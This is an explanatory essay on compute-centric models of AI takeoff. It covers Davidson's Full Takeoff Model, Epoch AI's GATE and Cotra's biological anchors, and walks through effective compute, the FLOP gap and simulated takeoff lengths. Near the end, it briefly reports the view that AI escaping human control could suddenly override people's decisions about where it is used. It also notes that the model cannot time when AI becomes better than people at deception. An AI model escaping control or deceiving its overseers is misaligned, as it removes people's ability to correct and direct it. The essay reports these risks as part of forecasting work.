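# How long from partial to full automation? Compute-centric models of AI takeoff and what they imply about superintelligence

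## What the models measure and the tools they share

Compute-centric takeoff models are economic simulations that tie what AI can do to the amount of computing used to train it. Researchers use them to estimate how soon AI that can do a fifth of human cognitive work would be able to do all of it, and how soon after that it would far surpass people. This period of rapid change is called "takeoff." Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, developed the best-known of these models for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI (2025), in *GATE*, followed with a model that gives investment decisions a larger role. Both models start from the same earlier estimate of how much computing human-level AI would require, and both use the same two tools from growth economics.

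The length of takeoff matters mostly because it determines how much warning people get. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the long technical text behind the 2023 summary, points out that a fast takeoff leaves little time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point where it is too late to act. A fast takeoff also leaves little time for the technology to spread beyond whoever is ahead.

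### Three intervals

People who argue about takeoff are often measuring different periods. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used "takeoff speed" for the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that very significantly surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Davidson measures an earlier period, from AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100 percent, because he thinks the more important disagreement is about that period. His median estimate is about three years. That figure doesn't include the further step to superintelligence, for which he gives a side estimate of less than a year.

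Neither figure includes the time it takes to deploy AI. An insurer with software that could settle every claim might still employ claims handlers for a decade, because the regulator requires a human signature or because nobody has rebuilt the filing system. Davidson leaves such lags out of his simulation, though he adjusts for them informally when he states his own beliefs.

The *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes capabilities takeoff, which is how fast AI's abilities grow, from impact takeoff, which is how fast its effects on the world grow. A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can be faster than the other. Rules and safety worries might hold back very capable systems for decades, which would slow their impact. Or firms might adopt advanced systems much more quickly than they adopted clumsy early ones, and then the impact would arrive over a shorter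 period than the abilities did.

Economic output is the natural measure of impact. One option is to measure how long annual growth in world output takes to rise from 5 percent to 20 percent. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test without such arbitrary endpoints, which counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The trouble with measures like these is that output can lag far behind ability. Building a house takes lumber and machinery no matter how clever the planning is, so in Davidson's growth model, going from 100 billion human-level AIs to a trillion might raise output by much less than a factor of two.

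Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important than capabilities takeoff, but he forecasts capabilities takeoff because forecasting impact requires all the same assumptions plus guesses about regulation, equipment and the tedious work of integrating new systems. Unlike output growth, the share of cognitive tasks that AI could take over can't be looked up, and he concedes some risk that his capability measures are artefacts of a growth model with no firm counterpart in reality. His prediction of three years between two milestones is hard to check because nobody can observe either milestone directly.

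### What counts as a fifth of cognitive work

In these models, a cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This covers nearly all office work and a good deal of manual work. A plumber's cognitive tasks include interpreting the noise in the pipes, choosing a repair and deciding from second to second where the wrench should go, but not physically turning it.

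To speak of 20 percent of such tasks one needs weights, and the *Takeoff speeds report* takes them from wages. The weight of a task is the total amount that people earned while doing it in 2020, divided by everything that people earned:

weight of task T = (sum over all people of pay earned while doing T) ÷ (sum over all people of pay)

Suppose an economy consists of a translator who earns $40,000 a year and a lawyer who earns $160,000. The translator spends half her time drafting translations, so drafting has a weight of $20,000 out of $200,000, or 10 percent. The lawyer spends half his time reading contracts, which has a weight of 40 percent. Both tasks take the same number of hours, but AI that could read the contracts would cover four times as much cognitive work as AI that could draft the translations.

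Fixing the weights at their 2020 values keeps tasks from counting for less as AI makes them cheap. The measure also becomes dated, because people keep inventing new kinds of work that nobody was paid to do in 2020.

Davidson defines his milestones by the share of tasks that AI could "readily" automate. This means that organisations could profitably do the engineering and rearrange the work so that AI can do the task, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not they actually do so. Even a very capable system would not meet this definition for a job it could handle only after five years of reorganisation.

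Performing a task is also different from automating it. If people worldwide write a billion emails a day, one AI that writes excellent emails can perform the task, but it has automated the task only when there is enough computing to run copies that together write more than a billion a day. Davidson finds that a shortage of computing for running AI rarely delays automation in his simulations, because training a very capable system takes so much computing that the same chips can afterwards run an enormous number of copies.

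Davidson calls the choice of 20 percent as the starting point fairly arbitrary. At 5 percent, a single success such as self-driving vehicles could be enough to reach the threshold without indicating much about AI in general. By 50 percent, the world might already be in the middle of the transformation whose onset he wanted to date. World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to labour, so 20 percent corresponds to about $10 trillion a year. When he wrote, estimates of the AI market ran from $10 billion to $100 billion, which suggested that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks. With a higher starting threshold, the same simulation would produce a shorter takeoff.

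### Effective compute

The models need some quantity that rises over time and brings new tasks within AI's reach. They use effective compute. FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is the unit in which people count computing: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. But a FLOP goes further with a good algorithm than with a bad one, and so Davidson multiplies:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

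"Software" here means the efficiency of algorithms relative to a base year, 2020 in Davidson's model. If 2025 algorithms need a tenth as many operations as 2020 algorithms to reach the same result, software equals 10.

Suppose that in 2020 a developer spends $10 million on a training run and each dollar buys 10^17 FLOP. The run uses 10^24 FLOP, and because software efficiency is set to 1 in 2020, its effective compute is also 10^24 FLOP. Five years later the developer spends $100 million, each dollar buys three times as much computing, and algorithms are ten times as efficient. The run now uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the better algorithms raise its effective compute to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 300, or about two and a half orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

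Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add. In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, with 2020 algorithms, some weaker AI takes 10^30 FLOP to train and human-level AI takes 10^36. If spending grows at 30 percent a year, hardware at 40 and software at 40, effective compute grows at 110 percent. These rates compound continuously, so effective compute triples every year, and the millionfold increase takes about 13 years. All of Davidson's modelling builds on this calculation, which divides a distance by a speed. His distance is the effective FLOP gap between 20 percent and 100 percent automation, for which his best guess is a factor of 10,000, and his speed is the growth rate of effective compute, which changes along the way.

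Epoch AI's documentation for GATE also defines effective compute as physical computing times software efficiency, but two differences affect comparisons with Davidson's figures. GATE uses 2025 as its base year, and it counts better training data as a software improvement, whereas Davidson does not model data as an input.

The definition implies a strong claim, that some amount of computing would have been enough to train human-level AI with the methods of 2020, and that every later discovery only reduces the amount needed. Critics of the approach dispute that more computing could make up for any missing idea.

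### Where the training requirement comes from

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), which is roughly AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast as before. Both models rely on this estimate. Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra reasoned from the only working examples of general intelligence, which are biological.

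Her favoured line of reasoning starts from the brain, which on her central estimate performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second. Artificial networks looked somewhat less refined than brains in 2020, so she allowed ten times that for a transformative one. From the proportions of existing networks she then worked out how many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) a network of this size would have, and arrived at around 3 × 10^14, a little below the number of synapses in a human brain. Larger networks need more training, in a relation that researchers had already measured on smaller ones. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language guide to the method, likens training to a massive amount of trial and error, and Cotra's formula in effect counts the trials and multiplies by the cost of each:

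training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computing the network uses per second of its own experience, P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants that convert parameters into the number of trials. H, the horizon length, is how much experience the network must go through before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. That may be about a second for guessing the next word in a sentence, but a year, or about 30 million seconds, for running a company. The choice of horizon alone can therefore change the estimate by more than seven orders of magnitude, so Cotra's medians run from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP. She named horizon length as her biggest source of uncertainty.

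She also considered other anchors: the computation animal brains did over all of evolution, the information in the human genome, and the learning a person does in a lifetime. She spread her credence over all of these and, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, reserved 10 percent for the possibility that they all fall far short. When she released the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described its figures as very much in flux.

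Other people used her figures in their models anyway. Davidson multiplied her central estimate of 10^35 FLOP by ten, to 10^36, on the grounds that full automation is harder than transformation. Epoch AI used 10^36.5, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. Both models rely on her estimate, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and any error in it would affect both.

Cotra's forecast left out AI that speeds up its own development. She thought it likely that networks with short horizons could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5 percent of paid work, including customer service calls and routine coding. But in her forecast these systems don't speed up the development of later ones. Spending, chip prices and algorithms follow their trends, and AI arrives when developers can afford the computing needed to train it. Davidson let the early systems contribute, and his median date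 for human-level AI was 2043, compared with her 2053. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes the ten-year difference to self-improvement. This slightly overstates the effect of self-improvement, since Davidson also allowed for larger training budgets and for the use of huge amounts of computing to run AI after training.

### Two tools from growth economics

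Anyone modelling how AI contributes to its own development has to specify how research effort turns into progress and how much effort AI adds when it can do only some of the work. Economists already had a standard way to do each.

Semi-endogenous growth theory deals with research. Progress comes from effort, and each further advance takes more effort than the last. The version in the *Takeoff speeds report* fits in a line:

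efficiency = constant × (cumulative research input)^r

Each time the total research ever done on a technology doubles, its efficiency doubles r times. If r is 1 and a field has put in 100 researcher-years so far, the next doubling of efficiency takes another 100, the one after that 200, and the one after that 400. If r is 2, the next doubling takes only 41 researcher-years, and if r is one half, it takes 300. Davidson's central values for r are 5.2 for the computing a dollar buys and 1.25 for algorithms. The computing value rests on decades of data on chip spending and prices. He got the algorithms value by halving an estimate based on much thinner evidence about image recognition, because he expected slower progress on a goal that nobody had yet reached.

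The name includes "semi" because progress slows if the number of researchers stops growing, as the same yearly effort adds a smaller and smaller share to the cumulative total of research. For the same reason, a surge in funding takes time to speed up progress. In one of Davidson's calculations, the growth of annual spending on chip research jumps from 5 to 17 percent, but the growth of the cumulative total takes about eight years to pass 10 percent. Epoch AI's version of the theory has separate terms for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers getting in each other's way, and its returns to research fall to zero as hardware and software near their technical limits.

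The other tool is the constant-elasticity production function, which says how much comes out when many different tasks go in. For N tasks of equal importance it reads:

output = [(T₁^ρ + T₂^ρ + … + T_N^ρ) ÷ N]^(1/ρ)

Each T is the amount of labour on one task, and the substitution parameter ρ measures how well abundant labour on one task can make up for a shortage on another. When ρ is negative, the tasks are complementary, and those short of labour limit output.

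Suppose a project consists of writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next, with one unit of labour on each and an output of 1. AI then supplies unlimited labour for the coding, while everything else stays the same. With ρ at -0.5, Davidson's best guess, an infinite amount of labour raised to the power -0.5 is zero, so the coding term drops out of the sum. Output is then (2/3)^(1/-0.5), which is (2/3)^-2, or 2.25. Even unlimited coding labour therefore makes the project only 2.25 times as productive.

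That calculation assumes that the human coders stay idle once AI does their work. Epoch AI offers this as an extreme option in GATE, where by default displaced workers move freely to the tasks that AI cannot do. If they move, each remaining task gets 50% more labour and output rises to about 3.4. The table shows both ceilings for other shares of tasks, along with the gain when AI only matches the workers it replaces and they move to the remaining tasks.

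| Share of tasks AI does | AI matches human output, people move | Unlimited AI, people stay put | Unlimited AI, people move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 33% | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The gains are concentrated near full automation, and at 100 percent the ceiling on them disappears. This is why the models treat full automation as different from earlier milestones. The fuller version of Davidson's model restores a ceiling by reserving some tasks for machinery that neither people nor AI can replace. His "wild guess" is that unlimited human-level AI with no additional equipment would raise world output about sixfold.

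The size of the gain depends heavily on ρ. In the coding example, with the coders left idle, the gain would be capped at 1.5 if ρ were -1 and at about 58 if ρ were -0.1, and there would be no cap if ρ were zero. Davidson describes the evidence behind his value of -0.5 as only weakly relevant, which is fair, since no economy has ever had unlimited labour for half of its tasks and none for the others.

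He applies the same function to research as to the economy at large, combining the two tools. The field in the earlier example has 100 researcher-years behind it and an r of 1. If it adds ten researcher-years annually, its next doubling of efficiency takes ten years. If AI takes over half of the research tasks, with as many copies as needed, effort rises eightfold and the doubling takes 15 months. The one after that takes two and a half years, unless AI has taken over more of the tasks by then.

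## The 2023 model and its three years from 20 to 100 percent

Davidson gets his three years by dividing the effective FLOP gap by the speed at which effective compute grows. This is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks (20%-AI) and AI that can do all of them (100%-AI). He estimates the gap from scattered evidence about AI and brains, and calculates the speed with a simulation, the Full Takeoff Model (FTM).

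### The distance: about four orders of magnitude

Davidson explains the gap with a picture from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who drew human abilities as a landscape and AI as water rising over it. Arithmetic lies on low ground and science near the peaks. If the area of each piece of land is proportional to what people earned with that skill in 2020, the gap is how far the water has to rise to go from covering 20 percent of the land to covering all of it.

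He estimates that training 100%-AI would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run when he wrote had used about 3 × 10^24, so the gap between 20%-AI and 100%-AI can't be more than about 12 OOMs. He also thought that a run 300 times larger would still fall short of 20%-AI, which lowers the maximum to about nine. The *Takeoff speeds report* roughly extrapolates AI revenues to put 20%-AI beyond 3 × 10^28 FLOP, which would leave at most seven and a half.

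The most direct evidence comes from comparing how much training different tasks need. The researcher Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT language models to larger models, and in his projection the first benchmark passed 90 percent with four to five OOMs less training compute than the last. Davidson cut this gap to three OOMs because newer training recipes get more out of each increase in compute, then added two because paid work is much more varied than a set of language tests. Other kinds of training could widen the gap. AlphaStar, a system that DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft II, had about as many parameters as the first GPT model but took four OOMs more compute to train. If some jobs need training like AlphaStar's and others only need training like GPT's, a gap of eight OOMs is plausible.

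He also looked at improvement within a single domain. He estimated that GPT-3 took about 2.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-2, and his "extremely rough sense" was that AI able to do a fifth of language-based work would need two more jumps of that size to do all of it. That again suggests about five OOMs, or four with the newer recipes. In the board game Go, going from the level of an intermediate amateur to that of the best player in the world takes between four and nine doublings of training compute, which is only one to three OOMs.

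The evidence from brains points to a smaller gap. Among people, a 10 percent larger brain is associated with about 4.5 more IQ points. Making a brain ten times larger takes 24 such steps, which Davidson extrapolates "heroically" to a gain of about 110 points. That would raise an IQ of 45, at which he guesses a person could do less than a fifth of paid work, to 155. A network ten times larger also needs about ten times as much data, so training it takes a hundred times the compute, a gap of two OOMs. Comparing humans with chimpanzees gives a gap of one or two OOMs.

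Both comparisons are flawed because they put all minds on a single scale. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers that someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply in their head. Machines with such uneven abilities might take over a fifth of paid work long before they can do the rest. The gap between automating 20 percent and 100 percent of work would then be larger than the gap between a small brain and a big one.

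Horizon length, Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, could also make the gap large. If 20%-AI can be trained on ten-second tasks but 100%-AI needs month-long tasks, this difference alone accounts for more than five orders of magnitude. Davidson gives the argument little weight because he isn't sure that horizon length is a useful concept or that it would differ so much between the two systems.

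However, automating part of a job is difficult in practice, which suggests a smaller gap in capability between 20%-AI and 100%-AI. Suppose AI can write a presentation from a properly formatted plan. Somebody still has to write the plan in that format, check the result and deliver the talk, and an office may decide that the saving isn't worth the disruption. If most jobs are like this, firms will get little use out of AI until it can do nearly the whole job, so 20%-AI will be almost as capable as 100%-AI. The definition of "readily" strengthens this argument, because it allows only a year for rearranging the work.

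The *Takeoff speeds report* gives each consideration a weight from 1 to 5:

| Evidence | Gap it suggests, in OOMs | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for 100%-AI | Sets a ceiling | 5 |
| Limits of AI systems in 2022 | Lowers the ceiling | 3 |
| Training compute across domains | About 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Training compute within one domain | About 5 | 3 |
| Brain size across species | About 3, possibly 1 | 2 |
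| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 3, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 | 2 |
| Difficulty of partial automation | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

The weighted average of the five rows with numbers is 4.2, counting "more than 5" as 5. Davidson used a similar average as one input to his best guess of four OOMs, and he wouldn't be surprised by anything from one to eight.

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer's written critique of the draft, objects to averaging these figures because several of them are lower bounds. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two OOMs and another shows that it is at least five, then the gap is at least five, and averaging the two gives an estimate that is too low. The reviewer also doubts that progress within one domain is relevant at all, since AI has crossed the whole human range in some domains without having started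 on others.

The point about lower bounds is hard to answer, and Davidson himself says the brain comparisons underestimate the gap. But the difficulty of partial automation isn't a lower bound, and it could offset some of the correction. Someone who accepts the rest of the framework should probably use a gap somewhat wider than four OOMs, which would make takeoff slower.

### The speed from human investment alone

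Davidson first asks how fast the largest training run would grow if people used AI only for demonstrations, not useful work. He assumes that companies and governments will eventually "wake up" to AI's value and start investing as fast as they can. In the FTM this happens when AI can readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks, or about $3 trillion of work a year. When he wrote, yearly investment in AI hardware and software was in the tens of billions of dollars, so he expects that after the wake-up money will be plentiful and growth will be limited by how fast factories and research teams can expand. He calls the resulting growth rates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data."

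The effective compute in the largest run has four sources of growth:

- **The number of chips in the world** grows at 22 percent a year. The revenue of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, had been growing at 14 to 29 percent, and munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew at 20 to 45 percent. A new chip factory takes two to five years to build.
- **The share of those chips in the largest run** grows at about 75 percent a year until the run uses roughly a tenth of the world's computing. This share had grown about twice as fast between 2012 and 2018, but he expects it to get harder to make so many chips work together. He thought there was room for a further three to four OOMs when he wrote, and that only one or two would be left by 2030.
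- **Computing per dollar** at first keeps growing at its recent rate of about 25 percent. He has spending on chip research grow at 17 percent a year after the wake-up, similar to American defence research in the 1950s, but faster spending takes years to show up in better chips.
- **Software** grows at 31 percent, because spending on it grows at 25 percent and each doubling of cumulative research doubles efficiency 1.25 times.

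Together these come to about 153 percent a year. The rates compound continuously, so a tenfold increase corresponds to 230 percent, and the largest training run initially grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year. Once the share of chips reaches its limit, the other three sources add about 0.4 OOMs a year, allowing for some speed-up in chip research.

Suppose the share of chips has room to grow by a factor of ten. It then covers one OOM of the gap, and the other sources have to cover the remaining three:

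years = (4 − 1) OOMs ÷ 0.4 OOMs per year ≈ 8

The result depends heavily on the size of the gap. If the gap is two OOMs, the larger share of chips covers half of it, and crossing it takes two or three years. If the gap is five OOMs, as the reviewer's argument suggests, crossing it takes about ten years. Cotra's original forecast had spending on training runs growing more slowly, and at her rates a gap of four OOMs would take 11 to 15 years to cross.

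### One time step of the simulation

The toy calculation leaves out any work that AI does along the way, and the FTM exists mainly to include it. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a version in which anyone can change the inputs and see the results. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations for Davidson.

At each time step, the model multiplies software, computing per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines how many tasks AI can do. On Davidson's best guesses, 10^32 effective FLOP is enough for 20 percent of cognitive tasks and 10^36 for all of them. Between these points, each further order of magnitude adds more tasks than the one before. The model makes the stretch from 1 to 20 percent half as long, in orders of magnitude, as the stretch from 20 to 100 percent, which puts the 1 percent mark at 10^30.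 Davidson's best guess is that the lower stretch is at least as long as the upper one, but building that in would have made many scenarios with a wide gap imply that AI was already earning far more than it was.

Next, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* uses three production functions to turn the available resources into output, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute, and AI supplies the labour for whichever tasks it can do. Capital means machines and equipment, except in software research, where it is replaced by the computing that researchers need for experiments.

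How much AI adds to output depends on how many copies of it developers run. If AI does a share x of the tasks and the people it replaces move to the rest, the gain lies between the value for AI that only matches human output and the value for unlimited AI:

smallest gain = 1 ÷ (1 − x)

largest gain = [1 ÷ (1 − x)]^(1 − 1/ρ)

With ρ at −0.5, the exponent in the second line is 3. When x is one half, the gain ranges from 2 to 8 (2³). The tasks reserved for machinery lower the maximum somewhat. Another of Davidson's wild guesses is that even unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would speed up hardware research only about a hundredfold until people built more equipment.

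The same arithmetic applies to research, where the gains from AI multiply the gains from hiring. If rising investment doubles the human effort in chip research and AI doubles what that effort achieves, total research input goes up fourfold. The model adds this input to all past research and uses the returns to research to calculate how much chips and algorithms improve. Better algorithms immediately help every existing chip, but a better chip design helps only as factories produce the new chips.

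Lastly, part of world output goes back into machinery and chips, and this investment grows with the economy. If AI raises economic growth from 3 to 7 percent a year, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster. The next time step starts with better software, cheaper computing and more money, so the largest run is bigger and AI can do more tasks.

The loop is weak at first. A simplified version in the *Takeoff speeds report*, which leaves out the limits from complementary tasks, makes it possible to see when it takes over:

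research input = (people)^(1 − f) × (effective compute running AI)^f

Here f is the share of research tasks that AI does. If f is 0.1, doubling effective compute raises research input by only 7 percent. Effective compute grows at about 100 percent a year, so AI adds f × 100 percent to the yearly growth of research input. Human effort in software research grows at 25 percent, so AI becomes the larger source of growth once it does about a quarter of the tasks. For spending on chips, the threshold is higher, at about 45 percent, because machinery does half of the work in the economy at large. The limits from complementary tasks would raise both thresholds.

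### From eight years to three

With AI's contribution switched off, the FTM gives about 12 years for a gap of four OOMs, compared with eight in the toy calculation. The extra time comes from frictions that the toy calculation leaves out. For example, a year's output of chips adds only a little to the existing stock, and twice as many researchers working at once make less than twice as much progress. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives 14 years for its version of this run.

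Including AI's contribution cuts the figure to about five years. Davidson summarises the effect as a speed-up of about 2.5 times, but it varies widely across runs in the longer report. In a best-guess scenario with long AI timelines, takeoff falls from 63.6 years to 15.7, a factor of four. When he sets all the inputs in the medium scenario to favour a fast takeoff, it falls only from 0.9 years to 0.4.

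Treating the inputs as uncertain shortens the estimate from five years to three. Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn values, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Each input was equally likely to fall on the slow or the fast side of Davidson's best guess. Related inputs tended to move together, so a draw with fast growth in software spending usually had fast growth in hardware spending too.

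Some of the simulation's draws were inconsistent with what AI could do at the time. If 100%-AI needs only 10^30 FLOP and the gap is six OOMs, then 20%-AI needs 10^24, and developers had already used more than that without producing it. The simulation redrew the other inputs whenever a combination implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of research. This removed many of the wide gaps, so the median gap fell from 4 OOMs to 3.3 and the median takeoff fell to about four years. AI research may also be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, in which case AI is already doing a large part of the research when it reaches a fifth of all cognitive work. This shortens the median takeoff by another year, to about three.

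The table shows the resulting distributions in years, all conditional on full automation of cognitive tasks by 2100. The third column of figures comes from a second set of runs with a median training requirement of 10^31 FLOP, for readers who find 10^36 too high.

| Percentile | Whole economy | Research tasks | Whole economy, 10^31 FLOP | Davidson's own view, whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
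| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 6.1 | 20 |

Takeoff looks slower for research tasks because the measurement starts earlier. If research is easier to automate than the economy as a whole, it reaches 20 percent automation while people are still doing nearly all the work of improving AI, so progress toward 100 percent is slow at first. By the time the whole economy reaches 20 percent, that slow period is over.

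The model's website reports a median of 3.6 years instead of 2.9, and a median date of 2045 for full automation instead of 2043. These differences may exist because Epoch AI was still developing the model after its release. They are small compared with the spread in any column of the table.

Davidson's own estimate has the same median as the simulation's but a much wider spread. He adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that the model can't represent. He also makes takeoff about 30 percent longer in general, since collecting data, moving people to new work and putting AI to use in research all take time. He doesn't account for any unusual effort to slow down out of caution.

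Most of the acceleration in the simulation comes at the very end. Ten years before full automation, the median doubling time for software is 2.9 years. It is still 1.2 years with two years to go, but drops to about ten weeks with one year to go. Over the same period, world output goes from doubling every 21 years to doubling in about eight months, though Davidson thinks this growth is too fast because AI in the model is deployed as soon as it is ready.

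Progress can be this fast without a sudden leap. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that takeoff should be slow, because a slightly worse AI would come before any extremely capable one and would already transform the world. Davidson accepts that progress will probably be continuous, but replies that the slightly worse AI might come only a little earlier. On Christiano's test, which compares successive doublings of world output, the simulation gives a 74 percent chance of a slow takeoff, or 49 percent with the lower training requirement.

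### How difficulty changes speed and timing

In the model, takeoff tends to be faster when 100%-AI is easier to build, as the results with a requirement of 10^31 FLOP show. This is partly because a low requirement leaves no room for a wide gap. Davidson's best guess for the gap would fall to two or three OOMs if the requirement were 10^30, and rise to five or six if it were 10^38 or more.

With an easy target, developers also reach 20%-AI early, while the largest training run still uses a tiny part of the world's chips. They can then enlarge the run very quickly without waiting for new factories. One company might buy most of a leading chipmaker's output for a year and make its next run a hundred times larger. If the gap is only two OOMs, that run could take it from 20%-AI to 100%-AI. Many of the simulated takeoffs that last less than a year happen roughly this way. Spending more on training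 runs beforehand would remove the risk of such a jump, because it would leave less room for growth. Davidson doesn't recommend this, since it could also bring the wake-up forward by many years.

If the difficulty of 100%-AI is held fixed, a smaller gap shortens takeoff but delays 100%-AI. Suppose 100%-AI takes 10^36 FLOP. If the gap is two OOMs, 20%-AI needs 10^34 FLOP, and people have to get that far with little help from AI, though takeoff is short after that. If the gap is six OOMs, 20%-AI needs only 10^30 FLOP and arrives many years earlier. Takeoff then lasts longer, but the world reaches 10^36 sooner because AI contributes to research over the last six OOMs instead of the last two. When Davidson varied the gap in the model, narrowing it enough to shorten takeoff by two years delayed 100%-AI by about three years.

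He used to think that if AI got stuck at 90 percent of tasks, the last 10 percent could delay full automation for a long time. The model changed his mind, because in it AI that can do 90 percent of tasks greatly speeds up research and attracts enormous investment, so automating the rest doesn't take long. He concluded that 100%-AI will probably arrive before 2060 unless the training requirement is very high and the gap is narrow, since useful early systems would otherwise speed up its development.

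### What the result depends on

To find out which inputs matter most, Davidson moved each one from a value that favours slow takeoff to a value that favours fast takeoff and left the others alone. In order of influence on the length of takeoff, they were:

1. the training requirement for 100%-AI
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. how much progress suffers when many researchers work in parallel
4. the returns to software research
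5. how much easier research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. how strongly the tasks AI can't do hold back research
7. how far longer thinking time can make up for a smaller training run.

The two most influential inputs are also among those with the weakest evidence. When Davidson varies all the inputs together in the medium scenario, takeoff takes anywhere from 0.4 to 27 years. The reviewer pointed out a weakness in the ranking of inputs. An input might matter little when all the others are set to Davidson's best guesses and a great deal when they aren't, so it would be better to average its effect over many combinations of the other inputs' values.

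Davidson lists several things that the model leaves out. It doesn't treat data separately, although AI might need training material that takes years to collect. People move to new work instantly when AI takes over their tasks. Davidson sets investment to grow faster after the wake-up, and he calls these assumptions "hacky" because the model doesn't calculate what companies or governments would gain by spending more. AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms but not on other technology, and including this other research would make world output grow faster. The model also can't predict when some of the events that matter most for safety would happen, such as AI becoming better than people at deception.

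Progress in the FTM is always smooth. Davidson gives only about a 6 percent chance of a large jump as AI approaches human ability, meaning more than ten years of progress at the previous rate arriving at once. The reviewer thought fast routes were more likely and wouldn't have been shocked if a new prompting trick or network design had led to full automation within a few years. If no such advance turned up and the model was right, the reviewer expected a slower takeoff than Davidson did, because of the wider gap.

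Another reason to expect a slower takeoff is that AI took decades to get through the human range in chess, checkers and Go, so it would be surprising if it got through most paid work in under ten years. Davidson suggests that the comparison may be unfair. Those decades include the progress from beginner to professional, and hardly anyone earns a living at the lower levels. Game-playing programs also received far less money, and they didn't help to build their successors. He still thinks the question is very important and needs more work.

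Davidson allows for some of the delay between having a capable system and using it, both through his definition of "readily" and by choosing a smaller gap than he otherwise would have. The reviewer doubted that a smaller gap could stand in for a delay. When AI improves its own software, each doubling can take less time than the last, but only if every improvement goes straight into use. A fixed delay of even a few months would eventually stop the doubling times from getting shorter, and changing the size of the gap can't reproduce that effect.

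If people keep AI under control, Davidson thinks the economy as a whole will take about ten years to go from actually using AI for 20 percent of tasks to using it for more than 95 percent, though he holds this view only weakly. Caution and regulation would account for much of the delay beyond the model's three years. He expects much shorter delays inside AI companies and chip factories, which face fewer rules and don't have to win over wary customers. If AI escaped human control, he thinks it could very suddenly override people's decisions about where it gets used.

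## Why the 2023 report put superintelligence within a year of full automation

Davidson's best guess is that superintelligence follows less than a year after AI can do every cognitive task, unless people deliberately slow down. The blog Astral Codex Ten quotes an earlier wording that gave 1 to 12 months. Davidson bases the guess on a short argument alongside the simulation, and says the question wasn't his main focus.

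Davidson counts the year from the first AGI (artificial general intelligence), his name for 100%-AI. This may arrive later than full automation does in the FTM. The simulation lets developers make up for a smaller training run by giving AI more time to think, such as by having it write a hundred answers and choose the best. Davidson thinks this could cut the training run needed for full automation by one to three OOMs. His argument about superintelligence requires AGI to work without the extra thinking time, so the year starts only after the full-sized training run.

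Some of the argument's inputs come from the FTM, which computes when developers train the first AGI, how many copies the world's chips can run, and how fast software and chips are improving by then. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, software in the simulation almost always doubles in under six months at that point. The FTM doesn't compute a date for superintelligence, because its scale of ability ends at 100 percent of tasks, and beyond that, more effective compute only adds AI labour. Davidson relies on his own judgement for the step from fast software progress to superintelligence.

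### From yearly doublings to monthly ones

Davidson estimates that human effort alone was already doubling software efficiency about once a year. AGI would multiply the labour going into software research more than tenfold. If ten times the labour makes progress ten times as fast, the next doubling would take a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. AGIs would also work without sleep and might think much faster than people, so he expects that doubling to take a month or less.

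The yearly doubling is faster than the rate he assumes elsewhere. Most measurements in particular areas of AI showed efficiency doubling every one to two years, but he assumes that human researchers would need two and a half years to double it for AGI. With a tenfold speed-up from that pace, the first doubling takes three months.

Ten times the labour could also yield much less than ten times the progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. If progress rises with the square root of labour, ten times as many workers make progress only 3.2 times as fast, and a doubling that took a year takes about four months.

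Past data can't easily show how much research effort crowding wastes. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that the historical record constrains only the combined effect of crowding and the returns to research. When effort has grown steadily, heavy crowding with high returns fits the data as well as light crowding with low returns. But if labour suddenly rose tenfold, the jump in progress would be much smaller under heavy crowding.

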